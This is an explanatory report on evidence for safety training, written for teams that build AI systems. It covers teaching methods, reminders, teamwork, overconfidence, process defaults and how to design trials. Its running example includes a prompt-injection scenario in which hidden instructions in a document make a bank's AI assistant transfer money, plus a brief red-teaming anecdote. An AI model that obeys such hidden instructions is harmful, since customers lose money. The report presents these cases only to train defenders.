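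The reminder effect in the six-week trial may be the least likely to last. Lain and colleagues note that failing a test can make people more vigilant for a while without changing what they know or do in the long run, and six weeks is too short to tell whether that happened here. An employer who measures a course only once should therefore wait about six months. By then vigilance and quiz knowledge have probably faded, so any remaining gain is more likely to be a change in how people work.

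## Choosing the teaching method and what to change around it

Most of the trials in other workplaces compared training with no training. An employer who has already decided to train people needs comparisons between kinds of training, and those are scarcer and usually weaker. None of the comparisons here tested a safety course for people who build AI systems.

### Lecture or practice

Many safety trainers believe that workers learn safety by doing it, and the usual support is a meta-analysis, *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006). It combined 95 studies with 20,991 participants and sorted the courses by how actively trainees took part. The least engaging courses used lectures, pamphlets and videos, the middle group used step-by-step lessons and feedback, and the most engaging had trainees watch someone do the job properly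 and then practise it. Trainees in more engaging courses learned more and had fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries. A later paper, *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, puts the advantage of the most engaging methods over the least engaging at roughly threefold.

The results for behaviour were less clear, since every kind of course improved what workers did on the job. A course prevents accidents almost entirely by changing what people do, so if a method has better accident figures but does not clearly improve behaviour more than other methods, some of its success may be due to something other than the teaching.

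Hands-on training may look more effective because of the kind of firm that buys it. The studies were quasi-experimental, so chance did not decide who got which course. Firms that are already good at safety may be more likely to choose engaging courses, and they would have fewer accidents anyway. In *Is more engaging safety training always better in reducing accidents?*, Brahm and Singer (2013) looked at 2,787 Chilean firms between 2003 and 2009. Engaging courses at first seemed to work better, but the advantage lost most of its statistical significance once Brahm and Singer corrected for this difference between firms.

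Randomised trials avoid the problem, but there are few of them. The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010) found only three of fair or good quality that compared more and less engaging courses and measured behaviour. The differences were consistently small, and the review concluded that there was insufficient evidence that a single high-engagement session works better than a single session of another kind. Practice may still be useful, since two-thirds of the courses in the review had only one session, typically of two hours or less, which leaves little time for it.

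Burke (2011) wrote in a Tulane University magazine that the training method matters when the hazard is severe, but that engaging and less engaging courses work about equally well when it is mild. He attributes this partly to a "dread factor", which makes hands-on training more effective for people preparing to face something frightening. AI practitioners probably feel little of this dread, because the harm usually falls on somebody else. If a hidden instruction makes a bank's AI assistant transfer money, a customer loses it rather than the developer. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, combined 157 studies and found generally weaker effects when training protected outsiders than when it protected employees.

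Practice is still the better way to teach a skill such as attacking a system, because a lecturer can't see who has learned it. At the bank, trainees could get a copy of the assistant with no real accounts behind it and try to make it move money by hiding instructions in a document. The instructor would know within the hour who could do it. For a rule, such as which form to file before a launch, a page of text probably works as well and costs far less.

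### One session or several

The Institute for Work & Health's reviewers also found too few good studies to recommend how many sessions to hold, so this choice rests on indirect evidence. Scores on security quizzes fall back within months, which is a reason to repeat the material. But each extra session gives people another chance to drop out, as nearly half did at Meta.

Some people also fail to finish when all the training is held on one day. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a full-day AI training event for employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Of the 194 people on the standard programme, 71 did not submit the last exercise. Some had left, and others stayed but did not submit anything in time.

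A sensible compromise is a short course followed by a half-hour exercise some weeks later, in working hours. The exercise refreshes the skill and also serves as a delayed test. An employer with enough staff could check whether spacing helps by randomly assigning some people to four hours of training in one sitting and others to two hours in each of two months, then testing everyone on the same day six months later.

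### A course or a prompt at the moment of work

A well-timed reminder helped both the engineers in the Columbia trial and the staff in the six-week phishing trial. *TrainShield*, a browser extension, goes further and teaches people when they do something risky. If a user tries to send a credit card number to a chatbot or opens a page that looks like phishing, the extension interrupts with a multiple-choice question and a short explanation of the danger. It also blocks messages containing sensitive data until the user either deletes the data or finishes the lesson and chooses to send it anyway.

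In *TrainShield*, Pizzenti, Verna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to use the tool for about two weeks. On a five-point scale, the testers rated it 4.17 for being better than traditional training and 4.44 for real-time detection. They rated the relevance and clarity of its questions lower, at 3.78, and some couldn't see how a question related to the action it had interrupted. The testers were university colleagues and employees of a company, and there was no comparison group. Pizzenti and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't support any conclusions about behaviour.

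Even a proper trial of the extension might not show what the lesson adds, because the extension also blocks a button, and that can stop a leak whether or not the user learns anything. To find this out, an evaluator would have to give some people the block alone.

The same approach could work for AI developers wherever software can detect the risky step. For example, when a developer gives an assistant permission to move money, the platform could ask who will approve each transfer. Software can't easily detect when test results look good only because the tests reuse training examples, so someone has to have learned to look for that kind of hazard.

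### Alone or in teams

There is some evidence that organising trainees into groups helps. Brahm, Loch and Riquelme (2020), in *The Breakdown and Recovery of Cooperation in Large Groups*, studied a method in which workers train to advise their colleagues on safe behaviour. Cooperation broke down as more workers enrolled. In an experiment, the researchers then organised the workers into groups, and cooperation recovered while risky behaviour and accidents fell. An AI company that trains 200 volunteers might copy this by putting them in small groups that review one another's launches, instead of just adding them all to a mailing list.

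The Gap experiment suggests that dictating how people cooperate is a different matter. It involved 388 employees in 194 pairs, and everyone could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. In the second, each person worked alone on a reply to concerns about AI, such as privacy and job losses.

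| | Morning group (97 pairs) | Afternoon group (97 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the pair task | None | Meet by video, talk the plan through, have Copilot draft it from the transcript |
| Lesson for the individual task | Standard training on Copilot's features | "Partnership training": treat the AI as a thought partner and refine its answers |
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 | 71 |
| Average score of the plans, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
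| People who handed in the individual task | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score of those, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores | 76 | 67 |

The pairs with a compulsory procedure did much worse. They also listed fewer risks, scoring 2.5 out of 6 on that part, the one closest to safety work, against 4.1 for the others. About a third of the gap comes from the marking, because Farach and colleagues had an AI model score the plans and it gave long ones higher scores. The procedure was also hard to follow. Of the 62 afternoon pairs whose answers show how they worked, 23 never managed to meet. Teamwork itself is probably not the cause, since teams working with AI did best in another field experiment that Farach and colleagues cite, at Procter & Gamble.

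The partnership training had no clear effect. The difference in average scores could easily be chance, and 68% of the documents got full marks, which left little room for improvement. Farach and colleagues then compared only the documents that were handed in, and found that 77% of the afternoon group's got full marks, compared with 62% of the morning group's. But they chose that comparison after seeing how many documents had full marks, and it leaves out the people who handed in nothing. Among everyone assigned, 35% of the afternoon group and 39% of the morning group produced a perfect document, so the afternoon group had no advantage.

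The two groups differed in procedure, lesson and time of day at once, so any difference between their results is hard to explain. If the procedure frustrated people and the less committed went home, those left for the second task would have been stronger on average, and the lesson would look effective even if it had taught nothing. Farach and colleagues argue that tiredness alone can't explain the poor plans, because its effect would have to be nearly three times the largest found in research on time of day. That is a fair defence of the pair-task result, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about the lesson.

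Four groups would have separated the two treatments:

| | Standard lesson | Partnership lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Free to work as they like | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Compulsory procedure | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Each group would need both morning and afternoon participants. This design needs no extra participants, because the comparison between lessons still uses all 194 pairs, comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4.

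### Confidence without skill

The afternoon pairs at Gap wrote plans that scored almost a third lower than the morning pairs' plans, but they rated the task slightly higher, at 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.38. The rating included how productive they had been and how confident they were in the result. An employer who had only asked participants how it went would have seen no reason to change the procedure.

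Training people to use a tool can lead them to rely on it in the wrong places. According to Farach and colleagues, Dell'Acqua and other researchers found in an experiment with consultants that AI improved their work on tasks it could handle and harmed it on tasks it could not, and workers find it hard to tell which tasks are which. A course could create this problem if it makes reviewers comfortable using an AI assistant to find hazards but teaches them little about the hazards the assistant misses.

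More confidence can do harm even when skill improves as well. Suppose a developer judges 55% of doubtful designs correctly and sends half of them to a security colleague, who is right 90% of the time. A course raises her own accuracy to 65%, but she now feels competent and sends only one in ten. If the designs she sends are no harder than the rest, the share that someone judges correctly is

before the course: 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 90% = 72.5%

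after the course: 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 90% = 67.5%.

She has learned something, and the bank's assistants are less safe. A knowledge test would show only the improvement.

Evaluators can detect overconfidence by asking trainees how sure they are of each test answer. If trainees are 85% sure on average but right only 65% of the time, the course should teach them when to ask for help. *TrainShield* has a rough version of this check. New users rate their knowledge of a topic, then answer one question on it, and a wrong answer counts more against those who said they knew the topic.

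A three-minute lesson can also raise test scores. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, randomly assigned 151 American adults to one of two lessons of that length. One taught five principles for dealing with AI-enabled deception, such as checking important claims with an independent source. The other covered passwords, backups and software updates. On an 18-question test straight afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference of between one and two questions.

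The gain is probably real, because participants were assigned at random and both lessons took the same time. It looks as large as the 4 to 7 percentage points by which a good course might change practice, but it is a gain in test scores, not a change in practice. Aydin built the test around the five principles and scored some answers by how well they applied them, so people who had just heard the principles had a better idea of what the marker wanted. The typical participant finished the questions in under 13 minutes. Aydin leaves long-term behaviour to future research, so we don't know how the group would have done a month later or whether anyone went on to check a suspicious message at work.

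Aydin also reports that, in one scenario, the trained group was significantly less likely to choose to monitor employees' emails more closely (22.4% versus 32.0%). But with about 75 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

### From the course to the job

Bisbey and colleagues found that safety training improved learning by 1.18 standard deviations but the use of that learning on the job by only 0.61. Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, combined 100 samples and found a gain of 0.87 in knowledge. The smallest gain, 0.25, was in safety participation, meaning taking the initiative to make a workplace safer, as opposed to following its rules. That participation improved least matters for AI work, where a developer often has to raise a hazard that no rule mentions.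 The gains in the 2022 analysis may be overestimates, because 59 of the 100 samples had no control group.

People are more likely to retain a skill if they use it soon after training. The bank could hold its course the week before a real launch review, so that trainees apply it while they remember it. Farach and colleagues, citing a meta-analysis by Blume and colleagues (2010), say that a brief course often changes attitudes immediately, but that the change fades without reinforcement. Scheduling the course this way takes little effort, but the trainees' managers have to help with reinforcement.

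The best evidence on managers comes from *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in 12,761 Chilean firms with up to 50 workers each. The researchers worked with a safety organisation that was already visiting these firms and sending each manager a long, hard-to-read report. In randomly chosen firms, the manager also got a letter about teamwork on safety and 20 pamphlets to share with the workers. The pamphlets told workers that the safety plan existed, described the firm's main risks and explained how to get training.

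Firms in this group did more safety training and had 15% fewer accidents per worker than the control group. The reduction was still there 15 months later. Brahm and colleagues estimate that the extra training explains a substantial part of it, but not all. The letter and pamphlets produced a better result for accidents than most trials of safety training have.

Some managers were also randomly chosen to receive an email about their own firm's safety, such as how its accident record compared with the rest of its sector. The reduction in accidents was concentrated among them. Brahm and colleagues advise caution about this finding because the trial had limited power to detect such differences. Still, an AI company could copy the idea at almost no cost by telling each manager, before a course, how many of the team's last ten launches had a risk assessment written before the decision to launch.

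Even skilled people may achieve little without their managers' support. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Companies often brought red teamers in after a product was finished and just before its release, when the design was hard to change. One red teamer had made an AI system produce invented weather disasters. The leadership first thought the material might bring in social media traffic, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. He said this was because they wanted the defenders to win. Another red teamer described a team of four in which each person monitored a set list of keywords and discussions never went beyond the lists.

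A better course on attack techniques would have changed little for either of them, because one needed a manager who wanted to hear about failures and the other needed time and permission to look beyond the list. Ren and colleagues trace such problems to organisational resistance, inertia and mediocracy. They recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience, so the interviews show how an organisation can waste a red team's skills but not how often this happens. An employer can cheaply check for the problem by asking trainees, three months after a course, what they tried to do differently and who or what stopped them.

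### Changing the process instead of the person

Sometimes the employer can change the work so that the right action no longer depends on anyone remembering a course. A default makes the safe option happen unless someone switches it off. A checklist lists the steps to complete, and a release gate stops a product from launching until someone completes a required step.

Suppose the bank's developers build 100 assistants that can move money, and 60 of them ask a person to approve each transfer. A good course might raise that to 67. If the platform had approval on by default and one developer in ten switched it off, 90 assistants would have it. The default beats the course unless more than a third of developers switch it off. These numbers are invented, apart from the course's 7-point gain, but the gap is wide enough that large errors wouldn't change the result. In the 15-month phishing trial,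 too, a warning banner on the email did far more than a training page.

Changing the process should come before training when the right action is nearly always the same and software can detect when it is due, or when people already know what to do but are too busy to do it. High staff turnover is another reason to change the process first, because a default stays in place after people leave. In the Chilean trial, the letter and pamphlets had no effect in firms with high turnover.

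Training has to come first when nobody can write the rule in advance. A gate can require a developer to state whether hidden instructions could reach the assistant, but a developer who doesn't understand the attack will tick "no" and launch. The people who design the gate also need to understand the attack, or the gate will check the wrong things. Teams may also fill in forms only after they have made the decision, as Nahar and colleagues saw.

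Timing matters as much for a gate as for a red team. If the only check comes the day before release, the product is already finished and a manager has promised a date. The bank would do better to ask about approvals when a developer first requests the permission to move money, because a change then takes an afternoon.

New procedures can also make things worse, and employers rarely test them. At Gap, 26 of the 97 pairs that had to follow the compulsory procedure produced no plan. An employer can introduce a new pre-launch check for half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare the hazards caught and launches delayed in each half before extending the check to the rest.

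Most employers will need both training and changes around it, and the order matters. In the Chilean trial, the gains were concentrated in firms that already had some safety practices but not all of them. Brahm and colleagues suggest that the firms with the fewest faced too many basic, costly steps before cooperation could help. For the bank, the basic steps would be listing what each assistant can do, adding a setting that limits the assistants, and leaving it on by default. The course can then focus on cases where a developer has a good reason to turn the setting off.

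## One course for all or different courses for different groups

An employer who has chosen a course and the changes to accompany it still has to decide who should take it. Enrolling only some staff saves the time of people who would gain little, but to choose them well the employer needs to know how well the course works in each subgroup. Tailored versions cost more than a single course, and the employer needs to know how well every version works in every subgroup, which is harder to find out. Most of the evidence comes from students, health professionals, call-centre agents and office staff, not from AI practitioners.

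### When a second version pays

Suppose 60% of a bank's developers are novices at finding hazards in AI systems and 40% are experienced. The bank can buy a general course, which explains common attacks step by step, or an advanced one, which gives people unfamiliar systems to examine with little help. The table shows how much each course raises the share of hazards people find in a test, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

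| | Novices (60%) | Experienced (40%) | Average if everyone takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General course | +12 | +2 | +8.0 |
| Advanced course | +4 | +9 | +6.0 |

The general course is the better single course. If the bank gives each group the course that suits it, the average gain is

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.8 points,

which is 2.8 points more than the general course for all. The bank should ignore the more flattering comparison with the advanced course for all (4.8 points), because it would never have chosen that.

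The 2.8-point gain from tailoring comes from a crossover, in which the general course is best for novices and the advanced course is best for experienced staff. Tailored versions beat the best single course only if there is a crossover, and it must be large enough to justify the extra cost. A difference in how much the subgroups benefit is not enough. If the advanced course added only 1 point for experienced staff, the general course would still help novices six times as much as it helps experienced staff, a large interaction. But it would also be the better course for both groups, so tailoring would gain nothing.

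Selective enrolment can be worthwhile even without a crossover. If the bank sends only the novices on the general course, it gets 7.2 of the 8.0 points it would get by sending everyone, with 60% of the seats. The bank would then need to decide whether the remaining 0.8 points justify a day of every experienced developer's time.

Putting people in the wrong course quickly reduces the benefit of tailoring. If 20% of each group end up in the wrong course, novices gain 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4 points on average and experienced staff gain 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. The overall average falls to 9.28 points, and tailoring adds only 1.28. At an error rate of about 37%, it adds nothing. Errors do less harm if they mostly affect people near the dividing line, because someone halfway between novice and expert probably gains about as much from either course.

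In a review pack with eight planted hazards, a gain of 2.8 points means one more hazard found for every four or five developers. Sorting errors reduce the gain to 1.28 points, or one more hazard for every ten developers. Writing a second version costs roughly the same for 20 trainees as for 2,000, so it may be worthwhile for a large company but not for a small one. The bank should also consider other uses of the money. If a follow-up exercise would add 2 points for everyone, it would be a better choice than the second version.

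### Learning styles, a crossover without the evidence

According to the best-known theory of tailored teaching, people learn better when the method fits their learning style, such as pictures for "visual" learners and speech for "auditory" ones. Many tests of learning style only record the preferences people report. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) argued in *Learning Styles* that only evidence that the best method differs between learning styles could support the theory.

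To check the theory of learning styles, researchers sort people by style, randomly assign half of each group to each of two teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The theory is supported if the two groups do best with different methods. Almost nobody had run this experiment, and most of those who had did not find this pattern, according to *The actual “scientific” literature on learning styles is virtually nonexistent* in Maclean's.

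Pashler and colleagues add that many versions of the theory have never been properly tested, so it would be wrong to call them all refuted. But an untested crossover doesn't justify paying for two versions of a course. A supplier who offers to sort developers by learning style should have results from an experiment like this one, not just evidence that trainees enjoyed their own version more.

### Guidance that helps novices and hinders experts

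Researchers have found that detailed guidance can help beginners but hold back people who already know the subject, which they call the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, which condenses a chapter by the researchers Lee and Kalyuga, gives the usual explanation. People can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once. A novice who has to solve a problem unaided uses that capacity for trial and error, so a worked solution leaves more of it for learning. An expert recognises familiar patterns and doesn't need the worked solution, but still puts effort into comparing it with what she already knows.

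In one experiment, people read extracts from Shakespeare's plays with or without line-by-line modern translations and notes. Novices learned more with these aids, and Shakespeare experts learned more without them. The experts could not help checking the explanations against their own reading.

Another experiment found a weaker pattern. Psychology students kept learning journals, and some received prompts on what to think about. Prompts helped at first. By the second half of the semester, the two groups learned equally well, although the students with prompts were less motivated and put in less effort. Learning showed no crossover, because students with prompts never learned less than those without, so a teacher looking only at test results could have given everyone prompts all semester.

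A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod suggests that full crossovers are common enough to show up in the average. It combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. People with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while people with more prior knowledge learned more with low support, by 0.428 standard deviations. The effect was strongest in higher education, which is somewhat encouraging for those training adult professionals.

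Those figures allow a rough estimate of what tailoring could be worth. If 60% of trainees are novices, the best single course is the one with high support. Moving the other 40% to low support raises the average by

0.4 × 0.428 = 0.17 standard deviations.

If scores on a hazard test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate comes to 3.4 points, close to the 2.8 in the invented example. It is probably optimistic for an employer, because the studies measured learning, and some of any gain in learning doesn't carry over to people's work. The estimate also assumes that the gap between the bank's experienced developers and its novices is as large as the gap between experts and novices in these studies.

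Different groups may not need different courses. Lee and Kalyuga warn that the benefit of guidance often does not fully reverse when the gap in knowledge is small. They use "expertise" to mean knowledge of the particular task, so an engineer with 15 years in banking software who has never seen a prompt injection would count as a novice in a course on that subject. In a company where hardly anyone has tested an AI system for hidden instructions, the guided course is likely to be best for nearly everybody.

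The evidence from a study of people learning about AI is more mixed. For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students, most of them engineers, to teach themselves how large language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. They randomly assigned the students to use either only ChatGPT or anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final test and the other group 48%, although nine students dropped out of the ChatGPT group and 20 out of the other.

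Students' scores on the first test did not clearly predict how much they gained from ChatGPT (*p* = 0.2, so the study can't rule out a difference). Their skill at using AI tools, which Anand and Idan define as the ability to write clear prompts and check the answers, was a better predictor. It is unclear how they measured this skill, because they list it among the students' self-assessments in one place and say in another that they inferred it from behaviour. Still, the finding suggests that an employer can test people carefully on a subject and miss a skill that helps predict whether they will benefit from the teaching method.

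Some of the novices with ChatGPT also received a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. They averaged 45%, against 38% for novices without one, but the difference could fairly easily be due to chance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The right kind of support may therefore help novices more than extra time, but Anand and Idan gave the roadmap only to novices, so we don't know whether it would have hindered the advanced students.

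### Feedback on each person's own work

An employer can also tailor training to individuals. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied the call centre of a large European financial company, where agents already met one-to-one with a trainer about every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by picking three of an agent's calls, but both trainers and agents complained that these were unrepresentative. In 2023 the company began giving trainers an AI tool's analysis of every call, including the topic, how long the customer spent on hold and whether the agent used filler words.

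Average handling time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%. Agents with less than four months' service became 17% faster, and longer-serving agents became 7% faster. Newer agents improved most on the topics they had previously found difficult, and put customers on hold for less time. Longer-serving agents used fewer filler words, such as "um", and fewer hedges, such as "maybe". Customer satisfaction rose slightly, so agents do not seem to have saved time by rushing people.

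Both groups gained from the same programme, and the 17% and 7% gains differ in size but not in direction (an interaction without a crossover). This doesn't prove that novices and veterans need different courses. Fouarge and colleagues also point out that the estimated changes in speaking style were similar in size for both groups. These changes were statistically significant only among the longer-serving agents, perhaps because there were fewer new ones.

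The rollout was also staggered, not randomised. Two teams got the new system in May, two in July and the last in November. The company said it chose the order for no particular reason, and the teams' handling times had been moving in parallel beforehand. But with only five teams, a new manager or a local problem in one of them could affect the result. Training was individual both before and after the change, so the study compared coaching on three calls with coaching on all of them, and no group took a standard course.

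The result is still a good reason to find out what each person does badly before teaching them. This is harder in AI safety because there is less data on each person. The call centre's 147 agents handled about 188,000 calls in less than a year, or roughly 1,300 each, whereas a developer might write five risk assessments. Red teamers produce more material, and a trainer could look through a few hundred of a red teamer's attempted attacks to find the kinds of weakness they never test for.

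The larger gain among newer staff doesn't always hold either. Fouarge and colleagues list several studies in which AI tools helped less skilled workers most, but also one in which the more successful entrepreneurs gained more.

### Tailoring to obstacles

Health services have much more experience with tailoring programmes to obstacles to good practice instead of to types of people. Cochrane's *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice* gives the example of nurses in a busy clinic who find a guideline too long to use during short appointments. A tailored programme might give them a one-page summary or an electronic prompt, while an untailored one might send them the full guideline.

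The review behind that summary, *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (McHugh, Riordan and colleagues, 2026), covers 79 randomised trials. In the 23 with usable data comparing tailored and untailored programmes, tailoring raised the odds that professionals followed recommended practice by 49% (confidence interval 26% to 75%). If 50% of professionals would follow a guideline after an untailored programme, about 60% would after a tailored one. If only 20% would follow it after an untailored programme, about 27% would after a tailored one. McHugh and colleagues call the improvement slight and have moderate confidence in it, because results differed a lot between trials. The previous edition (Baker and colleagues, 2015) found a similar increase of 56%, but it pooled comparisons with untailored programmes and comparisons with no programme.

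In one of the new results, tailored programmes raised the odds by only 34% compared with no programme at all, which is less than the 49% found when they were compared with untailored programmes. This is probably because the two comparisons come from different trials, with different professionals and guidelines, and not because untailored programmes are worse than doing nothing. These differences make it hard to say how much of the 49% comes from tailoring. Tailored programmes also often had several parts, such as training sessions combined with feedback. In the clinic, a prompt might work better than a long document even if nobody had asked the nurses about their problems first.

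Careful tailoring can also fail. *Process evaluation of five tailored programs* (Jäger, Steinhäuser and colleagues, 2016) describes randomised trials in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and the UK. Each research team used interviews, surveys and group discussions to identify what stopped doctors and nurses from following advice on a chronic condition, such as obesity or depression in old age. The teams then ranked the obstacles and chose measures to address them. None of the five programmes improved the main outcome, how far professionals followed the advice. *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention*, which reports the English trial, concludes that the methods need more development before anyone can rely on them.

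The staff themselves had a better impression of the programme. For 36 of the 38 obstacles, at least two-thirds of those surveyed agreed, fully or partly, that it had changed the obstacle. The survey covered four countries, all except Norway, and an employer who had relied on it would have judged the programme a success in each of them. Part of the explanation may be that, on average, only 47% reported using the measures on offer. Choosing among obstacles was also hard. In interviews afterwards, professionals named 89 obstacles. The teams had known about 70% of these beforehand but had prioritised only 45%.

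Asking developers what stops them still costs the bank little and is worth doing. An elaborate study of obstacles is harder to justify, because Baker and colleagues found no evidence on whether tailored programmes are good value compared with other ways of changing practice.

### Those who need training and those who gain from it

Employers who enrol staff selectively often send the people who seem to be doing worst. This works only if those people respond to the training. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, tested a short online course on attitudes and behaviour towards women at work against a placebo, with 3,016 participants in a global organisation. The company had invited 10,983 employees, according to the British Psychological Society, so the results describe the minority who were willing to take part.

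The course changed attitudes but not behaviour in groups that were initially less supportive of women, and changed some behaviour in groups that were already strongly supportive. Chang and colleagues note that it therefore had limited effect on the people whose behaviour policymakers most want to change.

An employer deciding whom to enrol would have sent the least supportive staff if it judged the course by a survey of attitudes, but the most supportive if it judged the course by behaviour. A similar course on bias in AI could easily mislead a company in the same way if it persuaded sceptical developers that fairness matters but changed the work only of those who already thought so.

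The trial gives more reason for caution about the need for tailored courses than for adopting them. It tested one course against a placebo, so it can't show whether another version would have changed the behaviour of the less supportive groups. Finding a clear effect in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the two effects differ, particularly if one group is small.

### Four ways to sort staff

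An employer who does want to target training has to decide which differences between staff matter.

| Basis for grouping | What it tells the employer | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Which hazards people deal with and what they can change | Skill varies widely within a role | Choosing the subject and examples |
| Years of experience | Roughly how well people know their job | Veterans may be new to AI hazards | A stopgap when there is no test |
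| Score on a short test of the skill | What people can already do | Marking errors, cheating | Deciding how much guidance to give |
| Demographics | Very little about any one person's skill | Unfair, and sorts many people wrongly | None |

Role is the most natural basis for dividing staff, and for some subjects it is plainly right. Red teamers need practice in attacking systems, for example, and lawyers who will never attack one don't. That is a reason to teach different subjects to people in different jobs, but there is little evidence that engineers and designers need different versions of the same subject. In the RiskRAG experiment, developers, designers and media professionals all made better arguments with the same risk report. Changing only the examples takes less work, and the staff at Meta asked for cases closer to their own jobs.

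Years of experience made a difference in the call centre, where time in the job is a good guide to how many kinds of call someone has handled. It is a worse guide to how much someone knows about AI safety, because the technology changes quickly. A developer who joined last year from a company that builds AI agents may know more about prompt injection than her manager.

The best-supported way to group people is by their score on a short test of the skill, because researchers who compared novices and experts grouped them by what they knew about the task. The test should resemble the work, so the bank could give developers 20 minutes with a small version of the review pack that has two or three hazards. Such a short test will put some people in the wrong group, but mostly those near the dividing line, for whom the wrong group matters least. If a high score excuses people from part of the course,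 some will cheat, so the bank should supervise the test.

Asking people to place themselves in a group is easier than testing them and may work fairly well. In Anand and Idan's study, students' ratings of their own knowledge of machine learning correlated quite strongly (0.71) with their test scores. But a developer whose manager will see the answer has a reason to exaggerate, which those students did not. Preferences are a much poorer guide, as the correlation between preferring to study with a language model and being good at using one was only 0.26.

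Demographic groups are the worst basis for assigning courses, even if only efficiency matters. In the invented bank, half the developers might be men, of whom 65% are novices, and half women, of whom 55% are. If the bank sent all the men on the general course and all the women on the advanced one, men would gain 0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 2 = 8.5 points and women would gain 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 9 = 6.25. The average would be about 7.4 points, less than the 8.0 from giving everyone the general course, and most of the women would be on the wrong course. In the Columbia trial, there was no detectable difference between male and female engineers in how biased their code was. Sorting people by gender or ethnicity also treats them as representatives of a group, and in many countries it could be illegal discrimination.

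### What separate courses cost the staff

The other ways of sorting people can also be unfair. If managers look at who has taken the advanced course when they choose people for promotion, a 20-minute test can affect a career. People who disagree with their placement should be able to retake the test or join the harder course, and the bank should keep the scores away from those who decide on pay.

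Developers, especially senior engineers, may also resent a course that labels them as beginners. Someone embarrassed about being there is unlikely to ask the basic question she most needs answered. The bank can reduce this problem by naming a course after its subject, such as "Finding hidden instructions in documents", instead of its level. It also helps if colleagues don't know who was excused from which course.

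With separate courses, staff also lose a common vocabulary. A launch review goes badly if the developer, the security specialist and the manager each mean something different by "high risk". Poor communication between members of clinical teams was a common problem in McHugh and colleagues' trials, and teaching those members separately would not obviously help. Mixed classes also let novices learn from experienced colleagues. In the Dutch call centre, untrained agents improved slightly when their teammates had been trained. If separate classes reduce the course's benefit by just 1.3 points for everyone, that cancels the 1.28 points that tailoring added at the invented bank after allowing for sorting errors.

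These drawbacks come from splitting people up, so a course can avoid most of them by keeping people together and varying how much help each person gets. In the journal study, which used a version of this approach, teachers gradually withdrew prompts from each student according to how well that student was doing. These students learned more than those who kept the prompts throughout, and no one had to join a lower group.

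The bank could run one session for everybody on its vocabulary, its rule that a person must approve transfers, and how hidden instructions work. Everyone would then examine the same fictional assistant, but only those who scored low on the short test would get worked solutions. The trainer would remove the solutions as people improve. This costs much less than writing two courses, and the bank would still benefit if guidance does hinder its experienced developers. If nearly everyone scores low, the bank can give everyone the worked solutions instead of sorting them into groups.

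## Designing a trial that can show whether targeting pays

The bank's figures for how much each course helps novices and experienced developers are fictional. An employer who wants real figures has to run a trial. The most obvious design requires more staff than almost any employer has, but a few changes greatly reduce the number required.

### Groups, courses and the draw

The bank should define its subgroups before training starts by testing everyone on finding hazards, then choosing and recording the score that separates novices from experienced staff. Training changes people's scores, so if the bank sorted people by a test taken after the general course, the novices who had learned most would count as experienced, and the course would seem not to have helped those still counted as novices.

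The natural design randomly assigns people to one of three arms: no training, the general course regardless of experience, or matched training, which gives novices the general course and experienced staff the advanced one. The no-training arm shows whether either course works, so the bank should drop it only if it will train people whatever the result. The matched arm tests targeting as staff would experience it, including errors in sorting them by experience.

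In that design, novices take the same course in the general arm and the matched arm, so their results can't show a difference between the two and only add noise. It is better to randomise separately within each subgroup, giving novices either the general course or nothing, and experienced staff the general course, the advanced one or nothing. This also keeps the arms balanced. For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends randomising in small blocks, so that of every four experienced developers, for instance, two go to each course. Its 33 guidelines cover trials of how AI tools affect people's work, but most apply equally to a trial of training.

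The bank can randomize individuals or whole teams. Randomizing individuals is better unless trained staff would pass the lessons on to untrained colleagues, which would hide part of the training's effect.

Before the draw, the bank should register its plan with a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework. The plan states the main outcome, the subgroups, the number of people, the analysis and the smallest gain that would change the decision. One entry might read: "We will buy the advanced course if experienced staff find at least 3 points more hazards with it than with the general course, six months later." A company that won't publish its plan can send a dated copy to its auditors. Registration also lets readers see where a trial departed from its plan. They know that the Columbia trial fell far short of its planned 200 freelancers only because the researchers had registered that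 number.

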